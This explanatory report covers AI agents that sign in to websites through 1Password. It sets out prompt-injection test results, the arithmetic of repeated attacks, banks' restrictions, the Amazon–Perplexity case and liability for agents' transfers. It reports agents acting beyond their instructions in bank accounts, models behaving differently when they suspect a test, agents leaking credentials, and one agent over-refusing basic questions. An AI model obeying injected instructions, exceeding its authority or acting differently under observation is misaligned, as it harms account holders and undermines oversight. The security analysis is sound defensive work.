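Anthropic published detailed figures for browser agents on 1 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2. The company built 110 test environments, each with an attack placed where the agent was certain to encounter it, and ran each one ten times per model. A program checked whether each attack worked. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser. Anthropic tested them both with its safeguards off and in auto mode, which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions.

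| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

The results with safeguards are very good, and they are the more relevant ones for customers who use auto mode, since Claude Cowork always runs at least the scans. The results without safeguards show how much of the protection comes from software around the model. Sonnet 5 did best in those tests, so a newer or larger model isn't automatically safer. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 happened after a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology had switched the conversation to an older model.

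A result of zero successes doesn't rule out some risk. Ten attempts at the same page aren't really independent, so the estimate should use the 110 environments rather than the 1,100 attempts. If 2.7% of similar environments were vulnerable, the test would still record no successes about one time in twenty. If all the attempts were independent, the same would be true of a success rate of 0.27% per attempt.

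The attacks were also reused. Anthropic had developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. The company warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic used an attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* puts this attacker's success rate at 1% and describes it as still a meaningful risk.

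Adaptive attackers can succeed far more often under favorable conditions. For its coding tests, Anthropic used a tool from the security company Gray Swan that had trained on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, the tool succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the scans and 12.80% with them. Even with the scans, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. All the successes without the scans came from replies by the older model that had taken over. In tests where the agent operated a computer through its screen, which is closer to using a website, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts. Real attackers usually can't rehearse on the exact task, so the coding results are from a stress test and don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

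Gray Swan also runs a benchmark with attacks from public competitions, covering coding, tools and computer screens but not browser agents specifically. The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. Claude's figures therefore may not apply to other companies' agents connected to 1Password.

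Such scores go out of date quickly. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model scored 4.8%. The new attacks are the most likely explanation, though the test setup had also changed in other ways.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its instructions but 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside material, so nearly 3% of the hidden attacks succeeded. The companies used different tests, so these figures don't rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude. They also don't give a rate for dots signed in to websites.

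Outside researchers keep finding ways to compromise AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), published four days after 1Password for Claude launched, describes four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude's browser extension. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on business tasks by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

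Low rates in tests may also make the newest models look safer than they are. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voice suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model might be more careful when it suspects a test than on an ordinary shopping page. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge and, according to The Decoder, has admitted that it may never be fully solved.

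### How small rates add up

Let p be the chance that one hostile page takes control of the agent. The agent resists that page with probability 1 − p. If it meets n such pages, and each encounter is independent of the others, it resists all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each hostile page has a 0.1% chance of succeeding against the agent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

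| Chance per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's risk. It assumes that attempts are independent, and n includes only hostile pages, which are a tiny share of the web. An agent that visits one a month would take more than eight years to reach 100.

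Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is about 63%. A hidden instruction in the reviews of a popular product could reach many more agents.

Assuming that attempts are independent can make the result too high, because successes cluster in a few cases where the agent is weak, and repeating an attack elsewhere achieves little. In the browser test without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, ten at each of the 110 environments would have broken about 26 of them, but they broke only 10. The gap is smaller in Gray Swan's benchmark, where the first-attempt success rate of 0.6% against Claude Fable 5 would grow to 8.6% over 15 independent attempts, but the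 measured rate was 6.5%.

It can also make the result too low, because attackers learn from failure. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes experiments on small models that researchers had trained to resist hidden instructions. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because the unprotected model had failed them. Wording that works on one agent may also work on many others that use the same model, so a person's risk can jump from one week to the next even if their habits don't change.

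A successful prompt injection doesn't always cause a loss. Anthropic reviewed by hand the successful attacks in its browser test and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. A shop that requires confirmation can still stop an order after the agent has followed injected instructions.

### Why hiding the password still helps

If a stranger takes control of an agent for ten minutes while it is signed in to a shop, the agent can do roughly the same damage in that time whether its user pasted the password into the chat or used 1Password.

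Afterwards, the stranger may have the first person's password. If the shop doesn't ask for a one-time code, the stranger can use it to sign in next month from another computer, where none of the agent maker's safeguards apply. The stranger can also try the same password at other websites. The second person can end the misuse by signing the agent out, unless the cookie has leaked and still works, or the agent has changed the account. That person should still check the recovery email, the delivery addresses, and any newly connected apps or devices, then sign out everywhere.

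A pasted password can also leak without a hostile page during the task. Okta tested what agents do with credentials left in their context or memory. Its *Phishing the agent* reports that some agents revealed secrets found in prompts or configuration files, while one became so cautious that it refused to answer basic questions. Okta sells software for managing logins and so profits from this worry, but its tests aren't needed to show that a model can't reveal a password it never received.

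The comparison with pasting a password doesn't apply to every customer, because some would not have pasted one. Ami Vora of Anthropic said in 1Password's October press release that the company wants this kind of help to reach people who have "never before let an agent near their accounts". Without 1Password, these people's agents would stay signed out. With it, they gain convenience but take on the risks of a signed-in agent, and hiding the password only keeps those risks from being larger. A parcel-tracking account with no saved card is a sensible place for them to start.

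## Whether websites and banks accept agents that sign in

An agent needs permission from both the account's owner and the website. The owner gives permission by approving the sign-in, and this is the only permission 1Password handles. The website allows or refuses agents through the contract customers accept when they open an account (its terms of service) and through software that blocks unwanted visitors.

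Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September, a month before 1Password for Agents launched, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon's store from Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). People who had sent Muse shopping saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse had "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", but Amazon wanted more than hidden passwords. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part.

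1Password illustrates its approval prompt with an assistant buying something on Amazon. But even if a Muse user approved the Amazon login, Amazon could still block the agent.

### Agents in bank accounts

On 22 October 2026, the day 1Password for Agents launched, Axios reported that large US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills said many of these customers had given an agent their username and password. The agents were mostly following instructions, but the banks hadn't approved them. In other cases, Axios found signs of agents doing things nobody had authorized, such as calling a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

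An agent may break a bank's terms while following its user's instructions. Going beyond those instructions would be a problem even at a bank that allowed agents.

The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is weaker than the evidence that banks blocked them. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Reuters separately confirmed the blocking, while the claims that agents exceeded instructions came from Axios alone. Axios didn't say how many accounts were affected and identified no confirmed losses. A banking source told Reuters that activity isn't automatically unauthorized if the customer shared the login voluntarily, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

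Several banks announced restrictions in the week or so before the Axios report. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) covers JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Schwab and Wells Fargo, and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* includes Bank of America. Most still allow some form of open banking, in which a customer lets an approved company fetch account data through a channel the bank provides.

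| Company | Outside agents that sign in as the customer | What the company allows or plans instead |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not allowed | Read-only data through open banking providers such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Not allowed to sign in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through some open banking providers |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked, according to Axios's sources | No alternative reported |
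| Bank of America | Restricted, and not allowed to move money | Authorized connections that can read balances |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked, including Muse | A planned connection that can read information but not move money |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk, though the bank may block them | Not needed, since there is no general ban |

Morgan Stanley told CBS News that it had not observed any unauthorized agent activity on its platforms. A company could still block agents as a precaution without having seen such activity.

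Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said the firm blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week. According to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, he takes this as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their full accounts. The number is small, but Schwab can count only the agents it catches.

Since October, banks have put more of the responsibility on customers. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces that from 24 November the bank may treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Under Chase's new agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything the agent does. Citi, PNC and Citizens made similar changes in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

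The new wording seems broad enough to cover people who use 1Password. A Citi spokesperson described the risks of "sharing banking credentials or authorizing those tools to access their accounts". A customer who approves an autofill request has authorized a tool to access the account, even without sharing the password with the AI model.

### How far 1Password answers the banks

A Chase spokesperson told CBS News that customers should not give their usernames and passwords "to anyone". 1Password for Agents partly meets this objection, because the AI model never receives the password. But if the agent uses a remote browser, the password still has to reach someone else's machine, and a bank could reasonably count that as giving it to someone.

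Chase also prohibits third parties from signing in on a customer's behalf, and Citi has a similar rule. 1Password can't satisfy these rules by hiding the password, because the agent would still be using the account.

Banks also have trouble telling who has signed in. The banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use a customer's password, so National Law Review probably overstates the problem when it describes such an agent as indistinguishable from the customer to the bank's systems. Banks seem to have more trouble telling whose agent it is. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell one agent from another, and an agent the customer authorized from one that has gone rogue.

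Suppose a bank sees three sign-ins to the same account, all from unfamiliar computers and all with the correct password. The first is from the customer, on a hotel's computer. The second is from the customer's dot, in OpenAI's remote browser. The third is from a thief who stole the password and is using an automated browser. 1Password knows that the customer approved the dot's sign-in, but the bank presumably doesn't.

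A bank that accepts automated sign-ins from unfamiliar computers has to ignore one of the signs of account theft, unless it has another way to recognize the agents it wants to admit. This can affect even customers who never use an agent.

National Law Review also says that signing in with a customer's credentials defeats multi-factor authentication "by design". Multi-factor authentication requires another proof of identity besides the password, such as a one-time code. The criticism is only partly fair to 1Password. A thief with only the password still can't get in, and 1Password fills in the code for the agent only after the owner approves. But the bank also uses the code as evidence that the customer is present, and loses that evidence when software enters both the password and the code for an agent.

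Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorize money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. With 1Password, the user approves the sign-in before the agent has chosen a payment, so that approval doesn't authorize the payment. The bank could meet Moynihan's condition by asking the customer to confirm every payment in its phone app. This would also cover payments started by agents the bank had failed to detect.

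Agents could help by identifying themselves. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, and Web Bot Auth already lets an agent sign its requests. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. Its maker has little incentive to identify it to a website that will block it, even though websites have little reason to trust agents that hide.

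### The customer's choice and the bank's control

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, defended the agents after the Axios report. He wrote that there was "a world of difference" between agents that users had authorized, such as Muse and Grok Bot, and rogue agents whose actions could amount to cyberattacks. He conceded that customers who share their credentials might be breaking terms that require a human to log in, but said such logins were "in no way cyberattacks".

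The argument for letting customers choose is strong, because the money and the information belong to them and many people already get help with both from a relative or an accountant. A company can also have selfish reasons for keeping agents out. Perplexity, for example, claimed that Amazon dislikes agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

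Banks have a similar conflict of interest. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move savings out of checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% interest, into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own service for moving customers' spare cash, PYMNTS reports, so an outside agent that did the same would compete with it.

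Still, the banks' security concerns are real. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, warned that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account. It judged models' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. That judgment seems too harsh for the best agents, given Anthropic's results with its safeguards on. But a bank often can't tell which agent has signed in or whether its safeguards are on, so it has to plan for the weaker ones.

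According to Digital Trends, Wurster worries that neither Schwab nor the client can control an outside agent, and that it's unclear who would be liable for a mistake. This is a good reason to block agents if the bank would have to refund the loss, but a weaker one if the bank's terms make the customer responsible for everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's approach is more consistent because the customer takes the risk but also gets to use the agent.

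Sacks and the banks disagree less than it seems from their statements. Sacks said that banks wanting to limit agents could give them read-only permission, and called full access with the user's credentials "a different risk category" that needed care. Most of the banks already accept read-only access in some form. Sacks and the banks mainly disagree about whether the customer or the bank should decide on any access beyond that.

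### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

US courts have started to consider whether a website can use anti-hacking law to block an agent that is acting with a customer's permission. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, the AI browser that Zenity tested with 1Password's extension. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

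The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that the decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the agent as a tool, and that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed it.

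Smith was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. Courts must resolve real ambiguities in a criminal statute in favor of the accused.

Amazon replied that the user might not choose the store. In its example, reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, a user says only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software picks Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the pages. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

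The ruling gives less support to many of the agents that 1Password wants to connect. Muse runs in Meta's cloud and dots use a browser on OpenAI's servers, so a company's computer communicates directly with the website. Smith left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access.

An earlier Ninth Circuit case may be closer to Muse's situation. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and it sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon has likewise asked Meta to keep Muse out of its store. A court could still decide that Muse's user is the one in control, but Meta couldn't rely on the fact that made the difference for Comet.

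Even for Comet, the ruling doesn't give customers a right to use an agent. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms matter more if the customer is the one who accesses the store, because the customer agreed to them.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin says the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge trimmed some of Amazon's claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).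 The case continues, with no final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law and no order keeping Comet out in the meantime.

### Who bears a loss

If an agent sends money to the wrong person, US law may treat the customer very differently from the victim of a theft. The main rules for transfers from consumers' bank accounts are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Dayen explains in *The Smallest Regulations Can Make a Big Difference* that the regulation limits a customer's losses when somebody without "actual authority" makes a transfer that doesn't benefit the customer. The limit is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days, and $500 if the customer takes longer but reports the transfer within 60 days.

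The protection is much weaker if the customer gave the other person access. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law presumes that a transfer is authorized if the customer provided credentials so an agent could make payments, even if the agent then did something the customer never intended. The customer generally remains responsible until they tell the bank they have withdrawn permission.

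If a thief used a stolen password to take $2,000 from an account and the customer reported it the next day, the bank would have to cover at least $1,950. But if the customer had typed the password into a chat with an agent, and the agent sent the money because it misunderstood an instruction, the customer could lose all of it.

A customer who uses 1Password falls somewhere between these cases, and no court or regulator appears to have decided whether approving an autofill request counts as furnishing credentials. A bank would argue that it does, because the customer connected the agent, saw which login it requested, and deliberately let it into the account. The rule presumably exists to stop customers from giving someone access and then making the bank cover the losses, and that reason applies whether or not the agent could read the password.

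The customer could answer that the agent never received the credentials, only one signed-in session, and couldn't start another without 1Password. If the customer furnished the password to anyone, it was to 1Password, which entered it only on the bank's own page. This argument is reasonable but rather technical, and the bank's argument seems more likely to succeed when the agent has simply made a mistake.

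The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might even help the bank. If an agent is only the customer's tool, a court could treat the agent's transfers as the customer's own, and it wouldn't matter who had the password. However, Smith limited the decision to computer-access law and expressly left other kinds of liability open.

The customer has a stronger case if a stranger hijacks the agent through prompt injection, because the customer never gave the stranger anything. In June 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation E, said in guidance that transfers are also unauthorized when someone "fraudulently induced" the customer to share account information. A customer could argue that tricking the agent is much the same as tricking its owner. But the guidance was about deceived people, and a bank could reply that the customer chose to give the agent access before any fraud took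 place.

The banks' new terms don't settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes, because they don't automatically override federal consumer protection law (Black Enterprise, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, 2026). Lawyers expect the question to reach the courts (Hill, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, 2026). When a senator asked who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, cited "a lot of unanswered questions" and took no position.

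The agent's maker might also have to pay. According to Mondaq, disputes between users and the companies behind payment agents are less settled than disputes with banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that AI companies should be liable for what they build, but a customer would still have to show that the maker had broken its contract or let the agent exceed its authority.

Until someone decides these questions, a credit card is a safer way for an agent to pay than a bank transfer. A cardholder can dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, although Mondaq notes that the merchant will usually bear the loss. Anyone whose agent misbehaves in a bank account should tell the bank at once that the agent no longer has permission, because disconnecting it in 1Password doesn't notify the bank.

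### Access that the website issues

A website can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent its own credential, such as a delegated token. To get one from a bank, the agent sends the customer to the bank's website. The customer signs in there, perhaps with autofill, and sees what the agent is asking to do. If the customer agrees, the bank issues the agent a token, so the agent never needs the customer's password. The agent presents the token with each request, and the bank refuses any request the token doesn't cover.

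Wells Fargo already lets customers limit what certain human representatives may do in an account, using the "Delegate Tools" described in its *Online Access Agreement*. Robinhood, an investment app, offers accounts for agents with separate funds, spending limits and a way to shut the agent off, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Robinhood still puts the risk on the customer, but an agent can lose only the money the customer has set aside for it.

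Schwab plans to let customers' AI tools check balances and do research through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Schwab would have to make these connections read-only through the permissions it grants, because MCP doesn't do so itself.

| | Password autofill through 1Password | Token issued by the website |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | None beyond those the website applies to the customer | Any that the website offers, such as reading balances without moving money |
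| Ending the access | The user disconnects the agent in 1Password and signs out of the website | The customer or the website cancels the token, and the password stays the same |
| What the website sees | Usually a customer signing in, unless it detects the agent | Which app is making each request |
| Websites covered | Potentially any that has a password form and doesn't block the agent | Only those that have built a connection and accept the agent |

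For a bank account, the token is clearly better on the first three points. An agent with a read-only token can't transfer money even if a prompt injection takes full control of it, though it can still leak a list of the customer's purchases.

The main advantage of autofill is that it works on more websites, because a site doesn't have to build anything for 1Password to fill in its form. However, dots can use 1Password only on some sites. With a token, the website also decides what its customers can delegate, and its interests may differ from theirs.

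Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes an earlier dispute between banks and financial apps. One of the apps, Cushion, signed in to customers' bank accounts and used a chatbot to dispute fees, and it got almost $1 million of them refunded. One large bank threatened to block Cushion and urged it to use an approved connection instead. Cushion's founder, Paul Kesserwani, feared that the connection wouldn't let it dispute fees. Banks had sensible reasons to want outsiders to stop using customers' passwords, but moving Cushion to the safer, approved connection could also have ended a service that cost the banks money.

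US regulators could limit this power but haven't yet done so. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an open banking rule that required banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with third parties the customers had authorized. A federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, so the April 2026 deadline for the largest banks had no effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August. The open issues include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. The definition of a representative could determine whether personal agents qualify.

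### Permissions that describe a task

A token's scopes specify the kinds of action an agent may take, but a user usually wants it to do a particular task. Suppose a bank issues a token for bill payments of up to $200 each, and the user asks the agent to pay a $90 electricity bill. Hidden instructions in a fake invoice cause the agent to pay a stranger $180. The bank allows the payment because the token is genuine and the amount is within its limit. If the agent makes the same payment ten times, the stranger receives $1,800, though each payment is within the limit.

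*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on this kind of problem. It points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack its user's authority for a specific request. It recommends checking permission at every action, including whose authority the agent is using and what information led it to act. It also finds that limiting the combined effect of many individually acceptable actions remains one of the main unsolved problems.

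A daily total would catch the repeated payments in this example, and a list of approved payees would stop the first one. Other tasks are harder to write rules for. "Find me a better internet plan" may require an agent to read old bills, compare offers and perhaps cancel a contract, and the user may not know in advance which of these steps to allow.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on common standards for agents. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, announced a technical group chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, with co-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The alliance wants users to be able to authorize an agent's actions in a way that resists phishing, and it wants transactions to stay within limits the user controls. It also wants websites to be able to verify that an agent is acting for a particular user. Banks don't get that information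 when 1Password fills in a password.

A separate FIDO group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is working on payments. It will build on Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which are both meant to let a user authorize and control what an agent buys. If a shop could check a signed record that the user wanted one printer cartridge for at most $40, it could refuse an order for a subscription. Such a record describes the task more closely than a general permission to shop, but someone still has to write down the user's wishes accurately.

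Amazon's participation is encouraging because it suggests that a company can object to Muse without objecting to every outside agent. But Shikiar described the specifications as work still to be done, and each website will then have to adopt them. Large banks and shops have good reasons to adopt them, while a local library or small club may never do so. An agent renewing a library book will probably still have to use the password form.
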